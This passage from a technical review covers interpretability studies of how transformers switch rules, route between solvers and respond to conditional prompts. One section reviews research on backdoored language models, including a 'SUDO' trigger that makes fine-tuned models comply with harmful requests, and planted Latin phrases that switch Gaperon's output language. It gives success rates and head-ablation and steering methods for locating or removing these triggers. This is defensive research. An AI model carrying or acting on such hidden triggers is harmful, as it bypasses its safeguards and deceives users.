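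A proof shows why one fixed blend of solvers isn't enough. Suppose two kinds of data are equally common. Solver A is right on the first kind and off by D on the second, and solver B is the reverse. A blend that gives A the weight λ and B the weight 1 − λ is off by (1 − λ)D on the first kind and by λD on the second. Its average squared error is

½·[(1 − λ)²D² + λ²D²] = D²/4 + D²·(λ − ½)²

which is never less than D²/4. In the two-rule task, A outputs x and B outputs −x, so D is 2 in size and the smallest average error is 1. The best fixed blend outputs zero every time.

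The table compares the 306-million-parameter model with other methods. "Gap closed" is the share of the performance gap between the best single solver and an oracle that always uses the right solver. Route F1 measures agreement with the right solver from 0 to 100, balancing missed and false identifications.

| Method | Error | Gap closed | Route F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single solver | 0.239 | 0% | 48.2 |
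| Fixed blend | 0.219 | 22.5% | 59.7 |
| Blend with weights that depend on the episode | 0.184 | 61.8% | 72.8 |
| Learned choice of one solver per episode | 0.176 | 70.8% | 77.9 |
| 306-million-parameter transformer | 0.167 | 80.9% | 84.1 |
| Router given hand-computed statistics | 0.165 | 83.1% | 87.5 |
| Oracle | 0.150 | 100% | 100 |

The transformer kept the same route in 94.8% of pairs that differed only in format, and changed it as expected in 85.9% of pairs that differed in the kind of data. When all four solvers competed at once, it still closed 75.7% of the gap.

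A linear probe predicted the best solver from the middle layers with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With randomly reassigned labels, the score fell to 0.51. Zhang and Ma then patched the part of the residual stream that carries this information, replacing it with a copy from another episode, and counted how often the route changed to a chosen target solver.

| Source of the patch | Changed to the target | Changed to another solver | Increase in error |
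|---|---|---|---|
| Episode that suits the target solver | 73.8% | 9.7% | 0.012 |
| Random episode | 18.7% | 21.5% | 0.031 |
| Episode with the same route | 13.2% | 10.6% | 0.008 |
| Episode that suits a wrong solver | 24.5% | 39.8% | 0.037 |

The controls show that the effect depends on what the patch contains, not just on disturbing the model. But the error rose less than expected. Within the three pairs of data types, using the solver suited to the opposite type raises the error by 0.13 on average, so if the model had fully adopted the wrong solver in 73.8% of episodes, its error should have risen by roughly 0.1. Either the solvers nearly agreed on many of these episodes, or the patch often moved the answer just far enough to change which solver was closest.

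### Smooth mixing or a discrete choice

A broader objection is that a model could blend methods smoothly, with weights that depend on the episode, and still appear to choose one. If its answer lies between those of two solvers, the route changes when the weight passes one half, even if the weight moves only from 0.49 to 0.51. The proof doesn't address this objection because it covers only blends with the same weights for every episode.

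Zhang and Ma acknowledge this limit and respond with the two adaptive baselines in the table. The blend with episode-dependent weights and the learned choice of a single solver both close less of the gap than the transformer does. Zhang and Ma conclude that the transformer develops "route-like internal variables", but they don't claim that it contains a discrete router.

The comparison is weak evidence against smooth mixing. A flexible blend can always reproduce a discrete choice by setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0, so its lower score must come from what this baseline learned. Better information makes a large difference. A router that received the solvers' outputs and general statistics of the episode had a route F1 of 74.6, and hand-computed statistics raised this to 87.5. That gain is larger than the transformer's lead over the blend. The lead also depends on size, since the transformer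 with 167 million parameters closed only 64.0% of the gap, less than the learned choice of one solver did.

Another of Zhang and Ma's experiments fits the objection better than their reply. The 167-million-parameter model moved smoothly towards lasso as they gradually made the data sparser, and towards Huber regression as they added outliers. This isn't decisive, because an average over many episodes could hide abrupt changes that happen at different points in each one. Measuring where each answer falls between the two solvers' answers would be more informative. If the model made a discrete choice between solvers, most of its answers would be close to one solver's or the other's, even on ambiguous episodes.

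Smooth mixing can also produce nearly discrete behaviour without a separate mechanism for choosing. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) describes a transformer trained on Markov chains with memories of different lengths. Its ideal output blends the predictions for each length, but with enough data the blend concentrates on the simplest chain that fits. In Dalal and colleagues' task, three examples move the ideal weight on a rotation from 50% to 99.5%. Prompts with little evidence are therefore the best place to distinguish blending from choosing, because a Bayesian blend would still give both rules substantial weight.

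## Language models given conditional instructions or trained-in triggers

The small transformers trained on Markov chains have to infer the current rule from the sequence. With a pretrained language model, the prompt can state the rule in words, or training can build a switch into the weights, such as one that makes the model continue English text in French after a particular phrase.

### Separating the condition from the answer

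Thavarasa and Sukumar used the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", which always pairs a true condition with "dog" and a false one with "cat". A patch that changes the answer from "dog" to "cat" could therefore have carried either the condition's truth value or the output word.

Swapping the animals distinguishes the two. Thavarasa and Sukumar use what they call a four-donor design, with one base prompt and three donor prompts. The base prompt contains the standard rule and a number such as 7, and its right answer is "dog". They patch activations from the donor prompts into the base prompt layer by layer, at the last token. The last three columns show the answer after the patch, depending on what the copied activation encodes.

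| Donor | Rule | Number | Right answer | If it carries the condition | If it carries only the rule | If it carries the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | standard | 3 | cat | cat | dog | cat |
| Mapping | swapped | 7 | cat | dog | cat | cat |
| Null | swapped | 3 | dog | cat | cat | dog |

The mapping donor has a true condition but the answer "cat", and the null donor has a false condition but the answer "dog". These two prompts can therefore show whether a layer carries the condition or the answer, which the outcome donor can't.

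The flip rate is the share of items whose answer changes after the patch. Thavarasa and Sukumar count a change only if "dog" and "cat" together still have at least 30% of the probability, which excludes changes that occur merely because the patch broke the model.

They ran the test on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B in English, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala, translating everything except the digits and answer words. All 18 combinations of model and language had a middle layer where the flip rate was at least 0.96 for the outcome donor and at most 0.02 for the mapping donor. Seventeen also met a criterion fixed in advance, which required the null donor to reach 0.6 at the same layer. Qwen in Tamil reached 0.57 at that layer, but met the criterion two layers earlier, where the signal for the condition was strongest.

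The flip rates also show a sharp change between layers 22 and 23 of Gemma-3-4B. In English, the mapping donor's rate rises from 0.00 to 0.99, and the null donor's falls from about 1.0 to 0.00. The change is more gradual in Qwen, where the condition is clearest at layer 23 and the answer becomes dominant at layer 30.

The model seems to evaluate the condition at the number's position and then move the result. Patching that position has the most effect at layers 14 and 15 and none by layer 20. The middle layers also carry the result for other conditions, including whether a number belongs to the set {2, 3, 5, 7} and whether a letter is a vowel. One missing control is a patch between prompts with different thresholds. The number 6 is greater than 5 but not greater than 7, so such a patch would show whether these layers carry the truth of the condition or still something about the number.

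### When the rule enters

Neither depth shows the pattern in the table's "only the rule" column. The patch replaces the entire stream at the last token, so if later layers used a rule already present there after layer 22, the mapping donor would have changed the answer. In Gemma-3-4B, the rule must therefore reach the last token in layer 23, and only attention can bring it from earlier positions.

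A head might attend to worked examples with the same truth value as the new number and copy their answer word. This would reverse the roles in the attention solution to the two-rule task, because the input would determine where the head reads and the context would determine what it copies. Like an induction head, it would need no separate context variable. The published patching experiments don't test this possibility.

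They also don't prove that layer 23 finishes combining the condition with the rule. If the stream still held the two separately, the patch would copy both and produce the same flip rates as if the stream held the answer.

### The search for a reusable switch

Thavarasa and Sukumar next looked for a component that applies the mapping. They added attention heads to a patch one at a time, each time choosing the head that moved the answer most. They selected nearly the same heads with the mapping donor as with the outcome donor in every model, so they found no separate group of router heads. We would expect this result if the selected heads write the answer word, since both donors change "dog" to "cat".

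They then used a version of distributed alignment search to find a subspace of one, two, four or eight dimensions that switches the answer. They trained it on "dog" and "cat" at the layer where the answer first appears.

| Test of the subspace | Models | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts with dog/cat | All three | 100% |
| Prompts with fox/owl | All three | At most 1.3% |
| Dog/cat with the rule in Tamil | Gemma-3-4B | 97–100% |
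| Dog/cat with the rule in Chinese | Gemma-3-4B | 99% |
| Fox/owl, after training on dog/cat and block/allow | Gemma-3-4B | At most 0.9% |
| Flag/approve, after the same training | Gemma-3-4B | 0–46% |

The first row alone can't show whether the exchange affected a context variable that holds the rule or only the answer word, because both predict the same result when two prompts have the same number and opposite rules. The failure on "fox" and "owl" suggests that it affected the answer word, as does the success in Tamil and Chinese, where the answer words were the same. The partial success on "flag" and "approve" may come from their similarity in meaning to "block" and "allow".

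In the Gemma models, the subspace has a cosine similarity of 0.15 to 0.39 with the output direction, which writes the answer. That is well above what random directions would give but far from a match, although Thavarasa and Sukumar describe the subspace as largely the output direction. In Qwen, the similarity is below 0.1. It is safer to conclude that the subspace depends on the word pair than that it is the output direction.

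These results are evidence against a small linear subspace, at the last token in the tested layers, that reverses the answer for every pair of words. They don't rule out a reusable switch elsewhere in the prompt, or one that appears only after training on many pairs. Thavarasa and Sukumar didn't test nonlinear alignments. Such tests would need further controls, because flexible maps can succeed even on untrained networks.

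The model may also have no abstract "swapped" signal. Under both versions of the rule, the model should output the first word if the condition is true and the second otherwise. Only the order of the animals differs. A model that uses the condition to choose between the first and second word would apply the same procedure to both versions.

### Backdoors added by fine-tuning

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model is trained to produce when a trigger appears in the prompt. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. The trigger serves as the context, and the rest of the prompt is the input.

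In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to have one of three backdoors. The first makes the model label world news as sports after a trigger sentence. The second makes it refuse every request after "Current year: 2024". The third makes it comply with harmful requests that contain the word "SUDO".

To find the heads involved, they averaged each head's output over prompts with the trigger, inserted that average into runs without it, and measured how much more likely the backdoor's output became. They summed the averages for the 32 heads with the largest effect, about 3% of the total, into a backdoor vector. This is close to the method for building a function vector, with a trigger in place of worked examples.

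The table shows how often the backdoor's output appeared. For the vector, it gives the result at the most effective layer.

| Model and backdoor | Trigger present | Trigger present, 32 heads removed | Trigger present, vector subtracted | No trigger, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, news label | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama, fixed refusal | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% | 66.0% |
| Llama, harmful requests | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 85.2% |
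| Qwen, news label | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Qwen, fixed refusal | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen, harmful requests | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% | 26.6% |

Without the trigger or the vector, the rate was zero in every case. Vectors built from random heads had much smaller effects. The abstract states that removing about 3% of heads lowers the success rate by over 90%. The later version of the paper, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, repeats this claim. The claim holds for two of the six cases in the table.

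The fixed refusal is also a weak test of how a model combines context and input. It is the same for every request, so an additive switch that strongly favours its words would be enough to produce it. Complying with harmful requests is a stronger test, because each request needs a different answer.

A reproduction posted on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, found similar numbers for the fixed refusal but showed that they depend on matching one exact sentence. After 32 heads were removed, Llama produced that sentence about 65% of the time but still refused about 99% of requests, often saying "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry".

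The vector did better, but its effect was smaller than under the original metric. The reproduction compared the share of good answers after subtracting the vector with the model's share without a trigger. By that measure, the vector undid 46% of the backdoor's effect in Llama and 28% in Qwen, compared with 95% and 75% by the original metric. The best layer for Llama also moved from 20 to 11. After subtraction at layer 20, 69.5% of the answers were one slightly reworded refusal, so subtracting the vector there seems to have changed the wording of the refusal more than the decision to refuse.

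### A trigger planted in pretraining

Gaperon is a family of English–French language models whose developers planted harmless triggers in the pretraining data. Three Latin words make the models continue an English text in French, and three others make them continue it in German. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model.

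The trigger is three words long (nine tokens) and works 98.9% of the time. Every order of the words works at least 96% of the time except the complete reversal, which works 69.8% of the time. Scrambling the tokens across words mostly destroys the effect. The model therefore seems to detect each word separately and then check that all three are present, largely regardless of order.

Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger's embeddings with random noise, restored one part of the original run at a time, and measured how far the preference for French over English returned. They describe a circuit with three stages:

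1. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather information about the trigger at the last token. No head restores more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together restore 20–25%.
2. The signal passes through the middle layers at that position. Corrupting the last token's stream at any layer removes the effect.
3. The MLP in layer 31, the last layer, turns the signal into higher scores for French words. Restoring this MLP's output alone recovers about 62% of the effect.

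The attention in layer 17 restores another 22%, but this figure varies widely between prompts, and Kulumba and colleagues couldn't establish what that layer does.

The measured depth of the first stage depends on what replaces the trigger. Restoring the last token's residual stream at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when noise replaced the trigger, but 47% when common English words did. Kulumba and colleagues explain that noise also disrupts the heads in the next few layers, which still have to read from the trigger's positions. From layer 7 onwards, the two methods gave results within about three percentage points of each other.

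*Analyzing and Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* reports that early MLP layers, together with the initial embeddings, matter most in its backdoored models. This needn't conflict with the Gaperon circuit, because an MLP can recognise a single-token trigger, but only attention can gather nine tokens at one position.

The final stage could be largely additive. Kulumba and colleagues measure the difference in average score between a fixed set of French words and a fixed set of English ones. This measure doesn't distinguish raising every French word's score by the same amount from choosing the right French word for the sentence. If earlier layers already rank the French continuations correctly, a uniform boost would be enough, as it is for British spelling. Measuring the interaction contrast for particular French words in different sentences would test this.

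### A signal that language probes miss

Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes to tell French from English at each layer, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer. They classified English prompts that ended with the trigger as English through layers 17 to 26, and as French again only at the end. But corrupting the residual stream at the last token in those layers still stopped the switch to French, so the signal for the switch must have been present there. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that it travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's natural direction for French.

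The evidence for orthogonality is weaker than this wording suggests. They also computed the French direction as an average difference between paired sentences, but the pairs agreed on a direction only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the trigger signal is hardest to detect, they found "no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to".

The probes may also have learned a different variable. In their training sentences, the model reads and should write the same language. After the trigger, the model has read English but should write French, so a probe for the language of the text so far would correctly classify it as English. Training the probes on requests to translate English into French would separate the two variables, much as labelling pieces by ownership instead of colour settled the dispute over Othello.

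### Shared attention heads

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. In Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, they compared the attention heads that respond to the triggers with those that normally help choose the output language.

To find the trigger heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts with a real trigger, inserted that average into prompts with a fake Latin trigger of the same length, and measured how much more likely the first word of the French or German continuation became. To find the language heads, they did the same with averages from French or German passages, inserted into English ones. In each case, they kept the ten heads with the largest effects.

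The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two sets as the number of shared members divided by the number of distinct members across both. Lasnier and colleagues found values between 0.18 and 0.43, which means that the two sets of ten heads had three to six heads in common. Chance would give less than 0.01. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the sets shared five heads for French and six for German.

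Italian and Spanish have no triggers in these models, but many of the same heads were found using passages in those languages. The trigger is therefore unlikely to have created the language heads.

The head with the strongest overlap also produced similar outputs after the trigger and after ordinary text. Within a language, the cosine similarity between its average outputs in the two cases was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. The similarity between French and German outputs was closer to zero.

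Removing the shared heads made German continuations harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. It had almost no effect on French continuations in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways of producing it. So the shared heads can carry the signal for the trigger that Kulumba and colleagues traced, but they don't seem to be necessary.

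### Language choice as several decisions

*Translation Heads* (2026) examined 20 translation directions in Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. About 1% of attention heads accounted for much of the models' ability to translate. The heads that select the target language were different from those that preserve the meaning, which suggests that switching to French, for example, involves more than one process.

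*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) adds word order. In one example, the base prompt asks for a French translation of "the green car", and a second asks for a Dutch translation of "the red chair". French puts the noun before the adjective here, while Dutch puts the adjective first, so the next word should be "voiture" for the French prompt and "rode" for the Dutch one. The researchers copied activations from the Dutch prompt into the French one, layer by layer. The table shows what the patch changed in Llama 3 8B.

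| Patched layer | Favoured word | What came from the Dutch prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before 14 | voiture (French, "car") | Nothing |
| From 14 | verte (French, "green") | Word order |
| From 17 | groene (Dutch, "green") | Word order and language |
| From 19 | rode (Dutch, "red") | Word order, language and content |

Across three models and three types of sentence, word order changed at an earlier layer than language in eight of the nine combinations, and at the same layer in the ninth. Content always changed last. Word order alone had a small effect, however, raising the probability of the corresponding word by at most 10 percentage points on average, and by 2 points or less in mGPT, the smallest model.

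Decoding Llama 3's intermediate layers also shows that the model can apply French word order while its leading candidates are still English words. When it translates the German for "red apple" into French, these layers rank the English word "apple" above "red" before the French "pomme" becomes the top candidate.

Much of the effect of word order came from a single attention head in each of two models: head 25 in layer 14 of Llama 3 and head 0 in layer 15 of Aya Expanse. Replacing the head's output with its average over translations into another language shifted the prediction more when that language had a different word order than when it had the same one. The replacement hardly changed the preference for one language over another.

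However, the head's average outputs didn't cluster by word order. The researchers conclude that the head's role in syntax is functional and doesn't show up in the geometry of its activations. But the outputs could still encode word order linearly. Suppose two noun-first languages give the outputs (1, 10, 0) and (1, 0, 10), and an adjective-first language gives (−1, 10, 0). The first coordinate identifies the word order perfectly. Yet the two noun-first outputs have a cosine similarity of 0.01, while the first noun-first output and the adjective-first output have a similarity of 0.98, because the other coordinates are much larger.

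### Whether the trigger findings conflict

Both Gaperon studies include the same 8-billion-parameter model and the same French trigger, so different models can't explain the apparent conflict between an orthogonal signal and shared language heads. The results come from different layers, however. The probes miss the trigger in layers 17 to 26, while the three heads with the clearest overlap for French are in layers 27 and 30, so the signal could travel separately through the middle of the network and reach the ordinary language components near the end.

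The two findings would be compatible even at the same layer, because a shared head doesn't imply a shared direction in the residual stream. For example, if a head's value path reads the sum of two coordinates, the head copies the same amount from the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), even though they are perpendicular.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by training sparse autoencoders on the Gaperon models. They looked for features active at the end of the trigger but not in translation requests or ordinary text. They then added each feature to prompts without the trigger, and removed the selected features from prompts with it.

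Adding one feature to the residual stream at layer 15 made the 8-billion-parameter model write French in 89% of cases. Removing the selected features lowered the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%. Features from attention and MLP outputs at the same layer detected the trigger just as well but had almost no effect on the output language. In separate runs, a feature at layer 22, one of the layers where the language probes fail, produced French in 54% of cases. The signal there has a linear direction that is at least partly usable, so the probes' failure isn't evidence of a nonlinear encoding.

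By layer 31, the best French feature mostly promoted common French words. Adding it had almost no effect, and removing the selected features did not reduce the rate of French, which was 71% before and 77% after. Antoun and colleagues interpret these late features as signs of a choice the model has already made.

Sparse autoencoders trained without any examples of the trigger give some evidence that the trigger signal is separate from the direction for French. At layer 15, one of them contained a feature that produced French in 91% of cases. But when its reconstruction replaced the real activations, the trigger produced French only 16% of the time. The autoencoder had captured a direction for French but lost most of the trigger signal, which suggests that the two differ at that layer. This evidence is indirect, because a sparse autoencoder may also discard a signal because it is rare.

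German was easier to suppress than to produce. Removing features at layer 15 lowered the rate of German from 92% to zero, but adding a feature selected for the trigger rarely produced any. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of German in the training data. Yet adding a feature from an autoencoder trained without the trigger produced German in 93% of cases, so the model can write German when steered in a suitable direction. The features that best detect the trigger may not include that direction.

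The studies' results still differ on the late attention heads. Lasnier and colleagues found their clearest shared heads for French in layers 27 and 30, while Kulumba and colleagues found no substantial positive contribution from attention after layer 17. Their methods also differ, since one study inserts average outputs and measures the probability of a particular word, while the other restores outputs from the same prompt and measures a general preference for French. In addition, a list of the top ten heads doesn't show how large their effects are. The results do agree on layer 17, where Lasnier and colleagues found a head that responds to both the French and German triggers.

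## Experiments that tell the mechanisms apart

The Gaperon studies reach different conclusions about late attention heads, partly because they used different interventions and measured different outputs. Running a fixed series of tests on the same prompts avoids this problem. The series below first tests whether the context and the input interact, then looks for the component that combines them. The last two tests examine how the model encodes the context and how it responds to intermediate values.

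Four hand-built models of the two-rule task show what to expect:

- An additive switch outputs a·x + k·c.
- The MLP solution computes x·c with a pair of ReLU or gated neurons.
- The attention solution reads from x or −x depending on c, and outputs x·tanh(2c).
- In a mixed circuit, the context depends on two cues, s and t, each +1 or −1. For example, s could be the stated rule and t could be whether a later line reverses it. An MLP computes c = s·t, and an attention head uses the result in its query.

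In the table, "fixed" means that all four combinations of x and c use values stored from one of the runs. An affine fit is the best approximation by a weighted sum plus a constant.

| Test | Additive switch | MLP | Attention | Mixed circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Interaction contrast | 0 | 4 | 3.86 | 3.86 |
| 2. Effect of steering c from +1 to −1, for x = +1 and x = −1 | −2k, −2k | −2, +2 | −1.93, +1.93 | −1.93, +1.93 |
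| 3. Contrast with attention patterns fixed | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Answer after swapping only the patterns | Unchanged | Unchanged | Reversed | Reversed |
| 4. Contrast with MLP gates fixed | 0 | 0 | 3.86 | 0 if the gates read the cue that changes |
| 4. Contrast after an affine fit to the MLP | 0 | 0 | 3.86 | 0 |
| 4. Contrast after adding pairwise terms to the fit | 0 | 4 | 3.86 | 3.86 |
| 6. Output as c changes gradually | Line, same slope for both inputs | Line, opposite slopes | S-curve, opposite slopes | S-curve, opposite slopes |

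Test 5 is not in the table because it compares ways of encoding the context, and all four models encode c as a direction.

### Test 1: cross the input with the context

The researcher runs every input under both rules and calculates the interaction contrast for pairs of inputs. The measured output should be the difference between the two answers' scores before softmax, because softmax can create an interaction even when the scores are additive. For example, if "dog" leads "cat" by x + 2c + 1, the four leads are 4, 0, 2 and −2, and their contrast is zero. After softmax, the probabilities of "dog" are 0.98, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.12, and their contrast is −0.28.

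Layer normalisation can have a similar effect on the scores themselves. If the residual stream's norm is twice as large under the swapped rule, normalisation halves every score under that rule. A model that ignores the rule and answers x would then output x in one context and x/2 in the other, which gives a contrast of 1. Repeating the measurement with the normalisation scale fixed removes this effect.

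Inputs on which the rules agree provide another control. For example, the swapped rule could exchange "dog" and "cat" for numbers but not for letters, so that vowels are always "dog" and consonants always "cat". The correct answers then have a contrast of 4 for numbers and 0 for letters, so any contrast measured on letters estimates how much of the contrast comes from the rest of the network.

Some rule conflicts do not require an interaction. A model can follow both "greater than 5" and "greater than 8" by scoring a number n as n − 5.5 under one rule and n − 8.5 under the other, so switching rules only adds a constant to the score. A test for an interaction should therefore use rules that reverse the effect of the input, as swapping the animals does. The model also has to follow both rules. Thavarasa and Sukumar required at least 85% accuracy and discarded any item if the model got any of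 its four prompts wrong.

### Test 2: apply one steering vector to many inputs

Here the researcher adds a vector that should change the rule and records how the score changes for each input. An additive switch shifts every score by the same amount, while a context that multiplies the input shifts the score by −2x. Averaging over inputs can hide this difference. If 75% of the numbers are above 5, the multiplicative switch gives an average shift of −1, which looks like a moderate push towards "cat". Fitting the shift as α + βx separates the two cases, because β is zero for the additive switch and −2 for the multiplicative one.

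Steering effects with mixed signs do not prove that the model has a switch. Steering can also push some answers the wrong way because one vector fits a behaviour badly. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation for the reversals it reports.

The two explanations make different predictions. In the two-rule task, x determines the sign, so a researcher can fit β on half of the inputs and use it to predict the signs on the other half. The vector should also have no effect on inputs where the rules agree. Random vectors of the same length show how much effect any disturbance of that size would have. In one such comparison, Thavarasa and Sukumar found that patching along a learned direction for the condition's truth value produced 67% of the full change in score, compared with 3% for a random direction.

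This test cannot locate the step that combines context and input, because the MLP and attention solutions both produce shifts with opposite signs.

### Test 3: fix the attention patterns, then swap only the patterns

To test whether attention switches the rule, the researcher saves the attention weights from a run under the standard rule and reuses them in a run with the same input under the swapped rule. In the attention solution, 98% of the weight stays on x, so the output is 0.96x under both rules. In the MLP solution, the answer still reverses.

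The opposite intervention inserts the attention weights from the swapped-rule run into the standard run and leaves the value vectors unchanged. If this reverses the answer, the attention weights encode the choice between the rules. Both prompts must have corresponding tokens at the same positions, or the inserted weights will apply to the wrong tokens.

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) ran this test on small looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times. The models' task was to follow arrows between points in a graph. They trained two linear maps that alter the residual stream before one more pass through the layers. One map makes that pass move the answer forward one step, and the other makes it move two. They then ran both versions on the same graph and swapped only the second layer's attention patterns between the runs. Two-step answers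 rose from 0.1% to 65.9% in the one-step run, and one-step answers rose from 0.5% to 78.5% in the two-step run.

Patching a head's whole output would not have separated where the head reads from what it copies. Wu and colleagues show the difference with two graphs. The first has an arrow from C to D, and the run starts at C. The second has arrows from A to B and from C to E, and the run starts at A, so the right answer is B. If the head's attention pattern from the first run is patched into the second, the head should read the arrow from C, and the answer should be E. If the head's output is patched instead, the answer should be D. Pattern patches gave E in 77.8% of cases, and output patches gave D in 80.9%.

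The same experiments were repeated on Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model, with questions about who holds a letter after several people have passed it on. Steering raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 251 out of 256. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 heads from the steered run produced 248. Copying only the values produced none, as did using patterns from an unrelated problem, the wrong loop or comparison heads. These controls show that not just any change of pattern would have worked.

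Inserting the patterns reproduced less of the effect in the small models. Inserting the one-step map's patterns into a run without the map raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, compared with 99.7% for the map itself. Wu and colleagues chose these three models because their intermediate answers sometimes advanced by one step and sometimes by two, so other models might behave differently.

Fixing the attention pattern can also remove the contrast when the context does not control attention. Suppose the number determines where a head reads and the rule determines the values it reads there, so the output is c·tanh(2x). Using one pattern in all four runs reduces the contrast to zero, as in the attention solution. But swapping patterns between two prompts with the same number but different rules changes nothing, while swapping the values reverses the answer.

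The weights themselves show whether a context vector could redirect a head. If the vector changes the query by δ, the difference between the scores of positions i and j changes by

δ·(kᵢ − kⱼ)

where kᵢ and kⱼ are their keys. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) points out that a steering vector therefore redirects attention to some extent unless it is perpendicular to the relevant key differences. Small shifts in attention are therefore weak evidence that attention selects the rule. Adding the same vector to every key, by contrast, leaves the pattern unchanged, as *DISCO* (2025) proves.

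Steering does not always work through attention patterns. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found in *What Drives Representation Steering?* that freezing every attention score reduced the performance of refusal-steering vectors by only 8.83%. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) traces the effect of a late-layer vector mainly to the MLP and the final output matrix.

### Test 4: fix the MLP gates or replace the MLP

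In a gated layer, the researcher can store the gates from one run and use them in all four. If the stored gates come from a run under the standard rule, the gated pair from the two-rule task outputs x in every run. For ReLU neurons, the equivalent is to fix which neurons are active. If these are the neurons active at x = c = +1, the layer outputs x + c − 1, which gives 1, −1, −1 and −3. The contrast is zero in both cases.

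A more general test replaces the whole layer with its best affine fit. If h is the layer's input and f(h) its output, least squares gives

f(h) ≈ Bh + e, with B = Cov[f(h), h]·Cov[h]⁻¹

where Cov is the covariance and e is a constant. In the balanced two-rule task, x·c is uncorrelated with both x and c, so the best fit is zero for all four inputs. Adding products of pairs of input coordinates restores the right answers and a contrast of 4. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive both kinds of fit directly from the weights of ordinary and gated layers, assuming that the inputs have a normal distribution.

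That assumption can make the fit inaccurate. If we assume x and c are independent and normally distributed, the best quadratic fit to the ReLU pair contains the term 0.56xc. On the real inputs of +1 and −1, the fit gives a contrast of 2.26 instead of 4. Fitting to activations from the task avoids this error. Belrose and Rigg's quadratic fits explain over 95% of the variation in their networks' outputs, but those networks recognise handwritten digits.

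The choice of data can also make a switch look linear:

- A separate fit for each rule works perfectly, because the layer outputs x under one rule and −x under the other. A single fit has to cover both.
- If one of the four combinations is missing, x + c − 1 fits the other three perfectly. It gives −3 for the missing combination of x = c = −1, where the right answer is 1.
- An average over ordinary text includes few rule conflicts, so the fit may barely affect it.

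*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) shows that replacing an MLP with an affine map can do little harm on average. Balogh fitted the maps on 10,000 tokens and measured the change in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, on other text. Replacing the MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by 1.6%. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase ranged from 1.9% in layer 10 to 513% in layer 0. The replacements did almost no harm at most tokens and a lot at a few, and Balogh could not predict which tokens would be affected from the token alone.

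A rule switch could easily be among those few cases. When Chawla and colleagues removed the switching circuit from their Othello model, the total probability of legal moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964, but the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. Tests of an affine replacement should therefore use prompts on which the rules conflict. They should also include prompts on which the rules agree, to show how much the replacement damages the layer's other functions.

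Adding pairwise terms risks overfitting. A stream of 512 numbers has 131,328 pairwise products, including squares, so a fit that uses all of them can match its training data by chance. It is safer to start with the product of the readings for x and c, add others only if needed, and measure the contrast on new inputs. If that single product restores the contrast on those inputs, the interaction between x and c is enough to explain the layer's role.

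### Test 5: compare linear and nonlinear alignment maps

To test how the model encodes the context c, the researcher next compares the interchange accuracy of a linear and a nonlinear alignment map for c. For example, if the stream holds s and s·c, only a nonlinear map can isolate c, by multiplying the two coordinates.

Flexible maps can find variables that a network does not use, so the linear and nonlinear maps being compared should have the same number of coordinates for c, a similar number of trainable parameters and the same training examples. In one of their networks, Sutter and colleagues found that accuracy rose when they gave a nonlinear map more hidden units or reserved more coordinates for each variable. A large nonlinear map could therefore beat a small linear one just because it is larger. Maps with equal parameter counts can still differ in flexibility, so it is better to test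 several sizes of each.

| Result on new inputs | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Both maps work, and neither works on a random network | A linear encoding is sufficient |
| Only the nonlinear map works, and it fails on a random network | The encoding may be nonlinear |
| The nonlinear map also works on a random network | The map may be solving the task itself |
| Neither map works on new answer words | The maps may have found the answer, not the rule |

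The last row describes Thavarasa and Sukumar's linear subspace, which worked on "dog" and "cat" but failed on "fox" and "owl".

The second row is also inconclusive, because the map could have computed the context from simpler variables, like ownership and turn in Othello-GPT. A researcher should look for such variables before concluding that the context has a nonlinear encoding.

### Test 6: change the context gradually

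In the final test, the researcher moves the context signal from one value to the other in small steps and looks for thresholds. The table shows the outputs for x = +1. The last model uses two ReLU neurons to clip the context signal before a gated pair multiplies it by x:

ReLU(5c + 1) − ReLU(5c − 1) − 1

| Model | c = −2 | c = −1 | c = −0.5 | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
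| Gated pair | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
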